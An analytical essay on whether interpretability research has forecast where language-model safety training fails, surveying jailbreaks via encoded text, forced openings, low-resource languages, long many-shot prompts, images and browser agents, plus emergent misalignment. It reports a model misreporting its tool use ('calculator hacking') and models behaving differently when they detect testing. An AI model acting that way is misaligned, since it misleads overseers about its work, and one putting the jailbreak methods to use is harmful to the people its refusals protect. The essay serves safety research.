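# Has Interpretability Predicted Where AI Safety Training Fails, or Only Explained It Afterwards?

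## What would count as predicting a safety failure from inside a model?

Large language models are first trained to predict the next piece of text in a vast body of writing. After this stage, called pretraining, a model will often help with a dangerous request as readily as with a harmless one. Developers then use safety training to teach it to refuse harmful requests and avoid other harmful behavior. The training examples are finite, so developers rely on the model applying what it learned to everything else people type, and sometimes it does not. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model between input and output, and one of their aims is to show where safety training will fail before it does. Checking whether they have done this takes some care, mainly because the literature uses "predict" in both a loose and a strict sense.

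### The same request in two languages

A model might refuse a request in English for help with a crime, then answer the same request in Swahili. This change of language is an example of a distribution shift, a difference between the inputs or conditions of a model's training and those that come later. A safety generalization failure occurs when safe behavior does not persist after such a shift or after further training.

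The example is real. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested three small open models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages with a lot of text on the web, such as English and Japanese, but 43.9% in languages with very little, such as Swahili and Yoruba. In *LSR* (2026), a benchmark for four West African languages, refusal rates fell from about 90% in English to between 35% and 55% in those languages.

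The best models have mostly closed the gap between high-resource and low-resource languages, at least where researchers have rechecked it. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) repeats an older multilingual test on 13 models released in 2025 and 2026. For every frontier model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the difference stayed within 1%. The low-resource languages were Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, so the result may not hold for Yoruba or Hausa.

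### What researchers can see inside

A model breaks text into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a list of numbers, often thousands of them, called its activations. These can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A direction is a line in that space along which some concept or behavior varies. Aziz and colleagues used the standard method to build a harmfulness direction. They averaged the activations over harmful prompts, subtracted the average over harmless prompts, and scaled the result to length one. If $v$ is that vector and $h(x)$ is the activations for a prompt $x$, then the prompt's harmfulness score is $s(x) = h(x)^\top v$.

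A probe is a small classifier that estimates a property from a model's activations. The probe in *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) is a logistic regression, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds the results, and converts the sum to a probability that an AI agent's sequence of actions is unsafe. A sparse autoencoder re-expresses the activations as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The aim is for each feature to correspond to one concept. Attention heads are parts of the model itself, and each head determines how much information a token takes from each earlier token.

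Ablation means removing or neutralizing part of a model to see what changes. Ablating a direction $v$ means subtracting the component of the activations $h$ that lies along it, $h \leftarrow h - vv^\top h$. When Aziz and colleagues did this with the harmfulness direction in high-resource languages, refusal of harmful requests fell almost to zero in one model and below 15% in the other two, which is decent evidence that the direction is involved in refusal. A mechanistic account explains a behavior in terms of such parts and what they compute.

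Internal evidence is useful because models can produce the same output while differing inside in ways that matter later. A model that answers a harmful request in Swahili may have no internal sign of the harm, or a clear one that fails to trigger a refusal, and the reply looks the same either way. *DANGERLENS* (2026) compares models with closely matched refusal scores and finds that they can differ in how accessible hazardous concepts are inside them and in how they later respond to the same harmful training.

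### What testing leaves out

Behavioral testing, which means giving a model inputs and reading its outputs, covers only the inputs someone thought to try. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study from OpenAI, add two more troubles with the tests that developers run before release. Developers often pick the prompts for being difficult, so the failure rate on them is a poor guide to ordinary use. Models can also often tell that they are in a test, and may behave differently there. Their own remedy is to take real conversations with an earlier model and have the new model write the next reply. Even so, as they note, a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not turn up in a simulation of one million. (The chance that it does is roughly one in ten.)

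Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behavior or reach other practical goals. Their further claim that accurate prediction in new conditions is arguably impossible without such knowledge seems too strong. Williams and colleagues forecast failure rates from behavior alone, and across 60 forecasts the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But their method requires failures common enough to appear in the sample, in conversations that resemble past ones. Knowledge of a model's internals would therefore have to prove useful for predicting rarer failures or those in unfamiliar kinds of conversation.

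In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) say they would like AI models to come with something like engineering tolerances, which specify the edge cases where an instrument may fail. They also point out that interpretability researchers already predict what will happen when they ablate or alter an internal part of a model, but seldom predict what the model will do with an input it has not seen before, which is what a developer has to worry about.

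Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) make much the same demand in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, which asks how interpretability could serve as a test of models. They want claims about internals to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and they grade four families of methods on those standards, including probes and sparse autoencoders. They grade no family as meeting all three standards, and attention patterns as meeting none. That last result is slightly at odds with Li and colleagues' successful forecasts from attention patterns, though those forecasts were only for small models on artificial tasks.

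### Three grades of success

Lee and colleagues observe that any model output counts as a "prediction" in machine learning, including the label a probe puts on a prompt. A scientific prediction is a claim about what will happen under stated conditions, and its failure counts against the theory behind it. A paper can therefore report excellent predictions in the machine learning sense without having foreseen anything, so it helps to have separate names for the different things a mechanistic account can achieve.

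An explanation after the fact is a mechanistic account of a failure that behavioral testing had already found. For example, researchers might know that a model answers harmful requests in Swahili and then show that its harmfulness scores are lower for Swahili prompts.

An extension uses a model's internals to correctly predict new cases of a known kind of failure, or the size of that failure. For example, someone might measure harmfulness scores in Khmer and Amharic and, before running the test, use them to predict how often the model will refuse in each language.

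An advance discovery is a correct prediction, made from a model's internals, of a kind of failure that nobody had yet observed. Lee and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which nobody has ever thought of gender bias in machine translation. A researcher finds that a translation model's features for profession and gender are entangled, and on that basis alone writes test sentences that break the usual pairing, such as sentences about female doctors. If the model mistranslates them, the researcher has made an advance discovery.

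Philosophers have long disputed whether predicting a result supports a theory more than explaining it afterwards does. *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out the positions. The nineteenth-century philosopher William Whewell held that a theory that correctly predicts a surprising result cannot have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill thought such successes impressed only the ignorant. John Maynard Keynes argued that the date of a hypothesis adds nothing to the evidence for it, and that predictions look impressive because people who make them usually had independent grounds for the hypothesis.

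Keynes may be right in principle, but Karl Popper's complaint about theories that can stretch to fit any result is a serious one in this field, because a network contains billions of numbers and a patient researcher can nearly always find some internal difference between the prompts that failed and the prompts that did not. In a thought experiment by Patrick Maher, one person watches 99 coin flips, recites them back, and guesses the hundredth. Another person writes down all 100 beforehand and gets the first 99 right. Most people would bet on the second person's hundredth call, because that person evidently has a method.

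In the same debate, evidence is "use-novel" for a theory if nobody built the theory to fit it, even if the evidence already existed. Use-novel evidence is enough for an extension, so existing Khmer results can be a fair test of a forecast made from English activations. An advance discovery also requires that nobody has seen the failure yet.

### What makes a forecast fair

A prediction is fair if the forecaster makes it before knowing the outcome, it is specific enough to be wrong, it is based on the model's internals rather than on general reasoning about training, and it beats a simple baseline.

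Williams and colleagues' study is a good example of when to commit to a prediction, although it did not use model internals. They preregistered their hypotheses and froze forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehavior in GPT-5.4 before inspecting the measurements they had held back. One flaw is that the forecasts incorporated a change they made to their pipeline after the model's release. Committing to forecasts first matters because a researcher who already knows a result can fit a theory to it without noticing. Keeping part of the data out of a probe's training offers weaker protection, because the researcher can look at the held-out part and try again.

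Their hypotheses could also be proved wrong. One was that no new kind of misaligned behavior would occur in ChatGPT traffic at a rate of about 0.003% or more. A warning that safety training may be brittle in unusual contexts is too vague to test, because some unusual context will always confirm it. To be worth scoring, a forecast must specify the model, the change in conditions, and a rate or at least a ranking.

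It is harder to show that a prediction came from the model's internals, because people can guess many failures without examining them. Anyone who suspects that safety training used mostly English examples could guess that it would work poorly in Yoruba. Asking the model may also reveal as much as examining it. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this the elicitation confounder and build an experiment to remove it. They trained 720 small models to follow hidden decision rules, then gave an automated forecaster ten examples of a model's decisions, with or without the output of an interpretability tool. When the models had learned to explain their rules honestly, reading the explanation worked at least as well as any internal tool. When the models gave no explanation or a misleading one, tools that trace how strongly each part of the input affects the output improved accuracy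 by 3 to 5 percentage points, while sparse autoencoders gave no reliable improvement.

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any such tool can add. Let $D$ be the observed behavior, $V$ the model's own explanation, $W$ the internal readout, $X$ a new input and $Y$ the model's output on it. Adding $W$ raises the best achievable accuracy by at most

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)}$$

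where $I$ measures how much the readout reveals about the output beyond what the forecaster already had. If it only repeats what behavior shows, the gain is zero, however striking the readout looks.

A prediction can count even if the internal part it relies on doesn't cause the failure. Li and colleagues used attention patterns to forecast a model's rule, and ablation showed that some of those patterns worked against that rule.

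Even a simple baseline can be hard to beat. Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts with the assumption that each misbehavior would be as common in the new model as in the last one. Their method did better than this baseline in 11 of 20 categories, but no better on average. Rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more in 11 categories, and the method did better in 8 of those.

### What there is to forecast

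Some forecasts concern a single prompt. A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained model to comply with a request it would normally refuse, and one can try to predict from the model's activations whether a given attempt will work. *ForeSight* (2026) describes a system that uses the activations at the first token to forecast whether the finished response will be harmful. This is useful for a monitor that can cut the response off, but the forecast comes very late, after somebody has already written the prompt.

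A forecast about a kind of shift in the input would come earlier, such as whether refusal will hold when a request is in Khmer or arrives as an image. A probe that sorts individual prompts well may not help with such a forecast, because someone still has to think of Khmer and supply the prompts.

Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, can weaken safe behavior even when the data looks innocent. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) presents a method for forecasting this effect before training starts. In one test, fine-tuning on data with no safety content raised a model's rate of unsafe responses from 40.75% to 44.85%, while the method had forecast 52.10%. The method got the direction right and did better than the paper's random baseline, but it missed by about 7 points, and a forecast of no change would have missed by about 4.

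### Keeping score when failures are rare

Accuracy is a bad way to score forecasts of rare events. Suppose 20 of 1,000 new prompts will make the model fail. A forecaster who predicts "no failure" every time is 98% accurate but catches none of the failures. A probe that flags 50 prompts, including 15 of the 20 failures, is only 96% accurate.

| | Failures caught | False alarms | Accuracy | AUROC |
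|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no failure" | 0 of 20 | 0 | 98% | 0.5 |
| Probe | 15 of 20 | 35 | 96% | 0.86 |

A useless forecaster can have higher accuracy than a useful one. In 1884, Sergeant John Finley issued tornado forecasts for regions of the United States. According to *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page from the Australian weather research centre CAWCR, 96.6% of his 2,803 forecasts were correct. A critic pointed out that saying "no tornado" every time would have scored 98.2%. But that would have missed all 51 tornadoes that occurred, and Finley forecast 28 of them.

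AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids the problem. It is the probability that a score ranks a random positive case (here, a prompt that causes a failure) above a random negative one, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking gets 1, and giving every prompt the same score gets 0.5. *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* (Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues, 2024) shows that this baseline stays at 0.5 however rare the positives are.

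AUROC doesn't measure what share of a classifier's alarms are real. In simulations by Richardson and colleagues, a classifier's alarms were right 87% of the time when one case in ten was positive, but only 39% of the time when one in a hundred was, with no change in its AUROC. Failures in deployed models can be much rarer than one in a hundred. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 engaged in "calculator hacking", using its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, at a rate of 35.2 per 100,000. At that rate, the invented probe would raise about 3,600 alarms per 100,000 conversations, and about 26 of them would be real.

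An AUROC also means little without knowing which cases count as positive. The harmfulness scores of Aziz and colleagues separate harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC above 0.85 in most of their languages, including some where the models answered most of the harmful requests. The scores therefore detect harmful requests well but don't predict where refusal will fail, because the AUROC can be equally high in a language where the model refuses and in one where it complies.

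## How were the known failures of safety training to generalize first found?

To tell whether anyone predicted a failure from a model's internals, we need to know when researchers first saw it in the model's behavior. They found the eight failures described here between 2023 and 2025, all through behavioral testing, sometimes after fine-tuning the model. Some groups chose their prompts by using what they knew about how developers train models to work out where the training would probably fall short. This reasoning doesn't require looking inside a model, so it is a third source of predictions besides behavioral testing and interpretability.

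### Two hypotheses about training

By July 2023, users had been sharing jailbreaks for months. Many were role-playing scripts found by trial and error. That month, Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt published *Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?*, which proposed two reasons why such jailbreaks worked.

They called the first one competing objectives. Developers train a chat model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. These aims usually agree, but a prompt can make them conflict. Suppose a user asks for something harmful and also asks the model to begin its reply with an agreeable phrase. The phrase is harmless in itself, so instruction training makes the model likely to write it. Pretraining then makes the model likely to keep complying, because in ordinary text a refusal seldom follows such an opening.

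The other hypothesis, mismatched generalization, is that pretraining includes far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model picks up abilities that no safety example covers. One such ability is reading Base64, a scheme that writes data as strings of letters and digits. A model can therefore understand a harmful request in Base64 without having learned to refuse it.

Wei and colleagues used both hypotheses to design attacks and ran them on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, the leading models of the time. They drew 32 harmful requests from the companies' own safety tests, and at least one attack worked for each request. The Base64 attack failed on GPT-3.5 Turbo because the model couldn't read Base64 well enough. This fits the second hypothesis, since the failure appears when a model gains the ability that the attack relies on.

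They also listed other disguises that should work for the same reason, such as other ciphers and translation into other languages. The mention of translation is the closest this early history comes to a forecast that someone else then tested, though it predicted only a kind of failure, not how often it would happen. Refusal does carry over to some kinds of input that safety examples barely cover, and the idea of mismatched generalization can't be used to predict which ones.

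Later in July 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues published a stronger version of the agreeable-opening trick, an automated search for strings of characters that make such an opening likely. Some companies also let customers write the first words of the model's reply, so an attacker can supply the agreeable opening directly. In April 2024, Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues reported a 100% success rate against the Claude models they tested, using either this feature or prompts carried over from other models.

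### Languages, further training and images

In October 2023, Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach published *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*. They translated a standard set of harmful English requests with a public translation service and sent the results to GPT-4. When they could try several low-resource languages for each request, they got harmful answers to 79% of requests, compared with less than 1% in English. They attributed the difference to the unequal coverage of languages in safety training data, which is a form of mismatched generalization.

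In the same month Xiangyu Qi, Yi Zeng and colleagues published *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* They had a practical reason to study this, since Meta had released the weights of Llama 2 that July and OpenAI had begun letting customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo in August. They showed that fine-tuning on a handful of harmful examples was enough to remove refusal, which probably surprised few people. But when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, an ordinary dataset of instructions and helpful answers, the share of harmful requests it answered also rose, from about 5% to about 32%.

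The two hypotheses in *Jailbroken* don't cover this case, because they are about unusual inputs to a model that stays the same. An older idea, catastrophic forgetting, does cover it. Researchers had known for decades that neural networks tend to lose earlier skills when they train on something new. Anyone who thought of refusal as a skill could have guessed the direction of the result, though hardly its size.

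In June 2023 two groups showed that carefully optimized images could make a safety-trained model comply with harmful requests. They built on a decade of work on adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to fool an image classifier. These attacks needed heavy computation, so they are weak evidence of how safety training carries over to ordinary pictures. *FigStep*, which Yichen Gong and colleagues posted in November 2023, provides clearer evidence. It presented harmful requests as pictures of text, with no optimization, and in the published version the attack succeeded 82.5% of the time on average across six open models.

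### Long prompts, and a theorem that came first

A model's context window is the amount of text it can take in at once. Over 2023, the largest windows grew from a few thousand tokens to hundreds of thousands or more. In April 2024, Cem Anil and colleagues at Anthropic published *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, which examined how this growth affected safety. They filled prompts with invented dialogues in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, and put a real request at the end. Five dialogues had no effect, but with 256 the model consistently complied with the real request.

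The effect also grew in a regular way. If $p(n)$ is the probability of the harmful answer after $n$ dialogues, they found roughly a power law:

$$-\log p(n) \approx C\,n^{-a} + K$$

Here $C$, $a$ and $K$ are constants fitted to the measurements. Harmless tasks that a model learns from examples in its prompt followed the same kind of curve.

A year earlier, in April 2023, Yotam Wolf, Noam Wies and colleagues had proved a theorem that bears on this. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* they treat a model's output distribution as a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part:

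$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+$$

Safety training can make the weight $\alpha$ of the bad part very small, but the argument assumes that it stays above zero. Now feed the model sentences that are typical of the bad part. Each one is evidence that the text comes from $P_-$. If a sentence adds $\beta$ to the log-odds on average, then after $n$ sentences the odds of the bad part are roughly

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\, e^{\beta n}$$

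A long enough prompt overcomes any $\alpha$, however small, and the length needed grows only with $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1}{\alpha}$. If $\alpha$ is one in a million and $\beta$ is 0.1, the two parts become equally likely after about 138 sentences. Wolf and colleagues concluded that any behavior a model has some chance of showing can be brought out by some prompt, and longer prompts can make it more probable.

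The theorem seems to have partly anticipated many-shot jailbreaking. It came from probability theory, with no measurement of any model's internals. It got the direction right, and a developer who took it seriously in 2023 had a good reason to test long prompts before selling longer context windows. A long series of dialogues with a compliant assistant is also very close to the kind of prompt that the proof uses. But the theorem only establishes that such prompts exist. Nobody could measure $\alpha$ or $\beta$ for GPT-4 or Claude, so it gave no number of dialogues to try. The simple version of the mixture also predicts the wrong curve. With a constant $\beta$, $-\log p(n)$ should fall in a straight line and then flatten out exponentially, whereas Anil and colleagues measured a power law.

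The last of the 2024 failures concerns agents, models that act through tools such as a web browser. Companies were starting to give browsers to chat models whose safety training consisted mostly of conversations. In *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken as Browser Agents* (October 2024), Priyanshu Kumar and colleagues assembled 100 harmful browser tasks and found that agents refused much less reliably than the underlying chatbots. When people reworded the requests, an agent built on GPT-4o attempted 98 of the 100 tasks. Mismatched generalization can explain this result, but it could have explained almost any drop in refusal in a new setting.

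### An accident with insecure code

Researchers at Truthful AI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, came across emergent misalignment while studying whether models can describe their own habits, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). They first fine-tuned a model on examples of risky choices, and it described itself as "bold" and "risk-seeking", though no such words were in the data. They then fine-tuned a model on code with security holes. It rated the security of its own code at 15 out of 100 and its alignment, meaning how well its values matched human ones, at 40.

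That low score made the team wonder whether the model really had become misaligned. Anna Sztyber-Betley, a computer scientist at the Warsaw University of Technology, suggested asking it for a dangerous recipe, and the model refused. The researchers then tried innocent questions, such as what to do when bored or what the model thought about AI and humans. The replies included advice to take expired medicine and a wish to see humans enslaved. The lead therefore came from asking a model about itself. Zhong and colleagues had to control for this simpler alternative to internal tools in their experiment.

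Betley, Warncke and colleagues posted a preprint in February 2025 and published a later version in *Nature* in 2026, titled *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. Their main experiment fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which a user asks for help and the assistant replies with code that contains a vulnerability, without comment or warning. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new tasks of the same kind. More surprisingly, it also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to eight open-ended questions that had nothing to do with code, while the original GPT-4o never did.

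GPT-4o also served as the judge, scoring each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. The team discarded incoherent answers and counted the rest as misaligned if they scored below 30 for alignment. The 20% rate depends heavily on the questions. On a larger set, it was 5.9%, Quanta Magazine reports. The rate also varied by model, from close to zero for weaker models such as GPT-4o mini to about 50% for GPT-4.1.

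Three comparisons helped narrow down the cause. Training on secure code produced no such effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a computer security class. The team also fine-tuned a model to accept harmful requests, and it complied with them without becoming broadly malicious. The insecure-code model still refused most such requests, even though it had become more broadly malicious. Betley and colleagues infer that the intent the examples seem to reveal matters more than the code itself.

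### How long the explanations took

The table sets the date of each behavioral discovery beside that of an early account that drew on the model's activations or weights.

| Failure | Found in behavior | Headline result | Early internal account | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded text | July 2023 | Attacks worked on all 32 requests, in combination with other tricks | June 2024 | 11 months |
| Forced openings | July 2023 | 100% success on Claude models by April 2024 | June 2024 | 11 months |
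| Low-resource languages | October 2023 | 79% harmful answers, under 1% in English | May 2025 | 19 months |
| Benign fine-tuning | October 2023 | Harmful answers up from about 5% to 32% | February 2024 | 4 months |
| Text in images | November 2023 | 82.5% average success | October 2024 | 11 months |
| Very long prompts | April 2024 | No effect with 5 dialogues, consistent with 256 | None in the discovery paper | – |
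| Browser agents | October 2024 | 98 of 100 tasks attempted | None in the discovery paper | – |
| Emergent misalignment | February 2025 | 20% misaligned answers, 0% before | June 2025 | 4 months |

Earlier accounts may exist, so each lag is an upper limit. For forced openings, the lag ends with *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, in which Andy Arditi and colleagues examined how strings like those of Zou and colleagues affect a model's activations. For encoded text, it ends with a paper from the same month, in which Sarah Ball, Frauke Kreuter and Nina Panickssery compared activations across many types of jailbreak. Counting that paper is rather generous, since the small model they studied decoded text poorly.

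The date for benign fine-tuning comes from *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, the date for images from *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, and the date for languages from *Refusal Direction Is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*. For emergent misalignment, Betley and colleagues cite two accounts from June 2025, one based on a direction in the activations and the other on sparse autoencoder features.

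In all six dated rows, the behavior was observed before the interpretability account appeared, so these accounts explain the original failures after the fact. The two shortest lags are for failures caused by fine-tuning, possibly because researchers can directly compare the same model before and after the change. Some of these accounts could still extend to new cases.

### Did anyone see emergent misalignment coming?

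The supplementary information to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* states that, to the researchers' knowledge, nobody had predicted emergent misalignment. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, an interview recorded in the summer of 2026, Zershaaneh Qureshi asked Evans, who leads Truthful AI, whether anything had predicted it. Evans knew of no theory or conceptual argument that had implied it. In a forum comment, he said he had expected the opposite because fine-tuning through OpenAI's service usually leaves a model's other abilities intact, so the model should have stayed helpful and harmless on ordinary prompts.

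The team that discovered emergent misalignment also surveyed researchers about their result. A follow-up study, *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, describes this as a pre-registered survey of experts that failed to predict the result, which makes it sound somewhat more formal than the team's own accounts do. Evans told 80,000 Hours that it was "a little survey" in which the team asked people to predict the result without revealing that they already had it. When announcing the preprint, the team said that researchers had read a long list of possible experimental results, with the real ones mixed in, and rated how surprising each would be. They found the real ones very surprising.

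These descriptions don't give the number of respondents or their ratings, and they don't call the survey preregistered. The team did preregister a set of 48 further questions for testing the models, and the later description may have confused the two. Without the survey numbers, we can't tell how badly the experts did. The design does make their surprise slightly more informative, because respondents only had to recognize the result as plausible, which is easier than thinking of it.

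One of *Nature*'s referees did not find this surprising. In the journal's peer review file, *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, the referee argues that a narrow dataset could be expected to undo refusal everywhere, because Arditi and colleagues had already shown in 2024 that refusal depends on a single direction inside the model. If this were right, interpretability findings could have been used to predict emergent misalignment eight months before it was discovered.

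The team replied that losing refusal is a different phenomenon, and their argument is stronger. Someone who reasoned from the refusal direction would have expected the insecure-code model to start accepting harmful requests. The model mostly refused them, but gave malicious answers to harmless questions, where refusal is irrelevant. The referee also made the objection after seeing the result, and had called the observation novel in the first round of review.

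Writing about personas on internet forums comes closer. Since 2022, some writers there have treated a language model as a simulator of characters, of which the helpful assistant is only one. A widely read post from March 2023 described the "Waluigi effect", named after a Nintendo villain. It argued that training a model to play a well-behaved character makes that character's evil opposite easier to bring out. This sounds like a forecast in this area, but if safety training creates the evil opposite, a model without safety training should not have one. Evans (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk given in April 2025, reported the effect in base models, which have been through pretraining only. The comparison is a little rough, because the base models answered everything with code and the team had to phrase its questions as programming tasks.

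A better fit is a post from late 2023, which argued that a model learns a wide range of human manipulation and bad behavior in pretraining. Reinforcement learning, in which the model's answers earn scores, can then strengthen any of this behavior that fools the people giving the scores. The post's author has since maintained that this made emergent misalignment obvious more than a year in advance. The general idea resembles the explanation Evans later gave, that insecure code is more likely to come from a malicious assistant than a well-meaning one, so each training step makes the assistant slightly more malicious. But the post was about flattery and deceit that human scorers reward by mistake. It did not mention training on a narrow set of flawed examples or suggest that flaws in one subject would bring out malice in every other.

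The persona view could also have explained the opposite result, since a model that writes insecure code might be playing a careless programmer or an assistant with one bad habit. One defender of the view thinks malice is a much more likely reading of such code, but has conceded that a failure to find emergent misalignment would not have been strong evidence against the view. The 2023 post's author has also conceded that the experiment could have been run at least a year earlier, and that nobody guided by the theory ran it.

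## Has looking inside a model ever revealed a failure before anyone saw it in behavior?

Looking inside a model has revealed failures before anyone saw them in behavior, but not yet failures of safety training. At least twice, researchers have examined a network's internals, predicted a mistake it would make, and then shown that it makes that mistake. In two other cases, work on a model's internals turned up a new kind of failure, but the researchers either hadn't predicted it or may have thought of it for another reason. All four cases involve fairly mundane things: photographs, odd bits of vocabulary and line breaks.

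### A baseball that turns a whale into a shark

Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, mapped what an image classifier called InceptionV1 had learned. They ran a million photographs through it, recorded one set of activations from each, and placed similar sets close together on a flat map. They divided the map into cells and generated a picture for each, showing roughly what kind of image would produce the cell's average activations. They also estimated which labels each cell favored.

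The map was most useful for comparing two similar labels. One picture among the activations that favored "great white shark" over "grey whale" resembled both a shark's mouth and the red stitching on a baseball. The network seemed to use one detector for both, which suggested that adding a baseball to a photograph of a grey whale should push the label toward shark. A small baseball did that, and a larger one changed the label to "baseball". The network also seemed to recognize a scuba diver's air tank with its detector for steam locomotives, so adding a picture of a steam train to a photograph of a snorkeler should change the label to "scuba diver".

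The researchers then tested sets of ten such patches on 1,000 photographs of the relevant class. The patches changed the label to the intended one about 40% of the time, or half the time when the researchers chose the best corner and size. They compared each patch with a patch of random noise to check that the label wasn't changing just because the patch covered the original object.

Carter and colleagues chose ordinary objects as patches by looking at the map, and specified the wrong label in advance. They report that the map revealed these patches "before we knew to look for them", which makes this an advance discovery, though a narrow one. Other researchers had already shown in 2017 that a computer-optimized sticker could fool a classifier, and such stickers work much more reliably than ordinary objects.

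Some comparisons between labels yielded no working patch, and the article doesn't give the number of attempts, so the success rate is unknown. Random noise is also a weak baseline, because someone who had never seen the map might guess that noodles would make a frying pan look like a wok, though probably not that a baseball would make a whale look like a shark. The noodle patch worked less well.

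### Written words that mislead CLIP

CLIP is an OpenAI model trained to match images with captions. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found that some of its neurons respond to a concept in whatever form it appears. One neuron responds to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and the written word "spider". Another responds to piggy banks and to a row of dollar signs.

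This matters because of how CLIP chooses a label. If $x$ is the list of neuron activations for an image and $t$ is the list of numbers for a label's text, the label's score is roughly proportional to

$$x^\top W t$$

where $W$ is a fixed table of weights. Each neuron adds its own contribution to the score, regardless of what activated it. Writing on an object could therefore outweigh the object itself.

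To test this, Goh and colleagues overlaid short texts on 1,000 photographs, changing about 7% or 8% of the pixels. The word "trash" changed the label to "waste container" 95.4% of the time, "meow" changed it to "Siamese cat" 46.5% of the time, and dollar signs to "piggy bank" 36.4%. OpenAI believed that no earlier system had this weakness.

The failure was new, but it is less clear that studying neurons was what revealed it. The team found the three texts above by looking at neurons, and found six more by trying out short label names, including "shark", which worked 62.2% of the time. According to the article's list of contributions, Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, was the first to observe that it was learning to read. Radford proposed the attacks once the team knew that CLIP was using text to classify images. Anyone who knew that could have guessed, without examining neurons, that a written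 label might mislead it. The case counts as an advance discovery only if the team learned that CLIP could read by examining its internals, which is unclear from the list of contributions.

### Words that models could not repeat

In *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, published in early 2023, Rumbelow and Watkins described a failure they found while studying something else. A language model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, each of which enters the model as a list of numbers called its embedding. Rumbelow and Watkins grouped the embeddings of the 50,257 tokens in the GPT-2 vocabulary into clusters and looked up the token nearest the center of each to see what the cluster was about. The same few strange strings kept appearing, such as "SolidGoldMagikarp" and "TheNitromeFan".

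Rumbelow and Watkins found little about these strings online, so they asked ChatGPT, which couldn't repeat them. When asked to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp", it replied "distribute". A version of GPT-3 sometimes answered such requests with insults. A follow-up, *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023), tested three smaller models, which repeated only 18, 43 and 17 of 85 such tokens. The same models repeated at least 82 out of 100 when given ordinary words or nonsense strings.

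The likely explanation is that OpenAI built the vocabulary from web text full of usernames and game logs, then trained the models on more carefully chosen text. Some tokens hardly ever appeared in training, so the models never learned what to do with them.

Looking at embeddings clearly led to this discovery, but Rumbelow and Watkins didn't predict it. They asked ChatGPT out of curiosity and explained the result afterwards. They were also a bit lucky in where they looked. The odd tokens lay near the center of the vocabulary in two models, but in a third, GPT2-xl, they tended to lie as far from it as possible. This doesn't meet the strict definition of an advance discovery.

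Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, turned the accident into a method of prediction. At each training step, a model learns to make the correct next token more likely and all the others less likely. A token that is never correct only ever gets pushed down, so the output weights of all such tokens drift in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo average the output weights of tokens that they know to be unused, call the result $u$, and measure how far the weights $E_i$ of each token $i$ point away from it:

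$$d_i = 1 - \frac{E_i \cdot u}{\lVert E_i \rVert \, \lVert u \rVert}$$

A small $d_i$ suggests that the token rarely appeared in training. If a model has separate weights for reading and writing tokens, the method uses the size of the reading weights, which tend to stay small or shrink if the token never appears. The method then tests the most suspicious 2% of tokens by prompting the model to repeat each one, and confirms a failure if the model gives the token a probability below 1%.

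The researchers also ran this check on the whole vocabulary of an open model called OLMo, which shows how many failures the method missed. Of 49,575 tokens, 191 failed. Testing only the 993 tokens that the method flagged would have found 175 of these failures, or 92%, with 2% of the tests. About one in six flagged tokens failed, compared with one in 260 overall.

This is an extension, since the kind of failure was already known. It is a very good one because it ranks the tokens before testing them, counts all the misses, and worked on a wide range of models. A developer could get much the same information by counting how often each token occurs in the training data, but developers rarely publish that data. Land and Bartolo add that such tokens might help people get around a model's safeguards, although their tests only measure repetition.

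### Why repeating a word makes a model lose the thread

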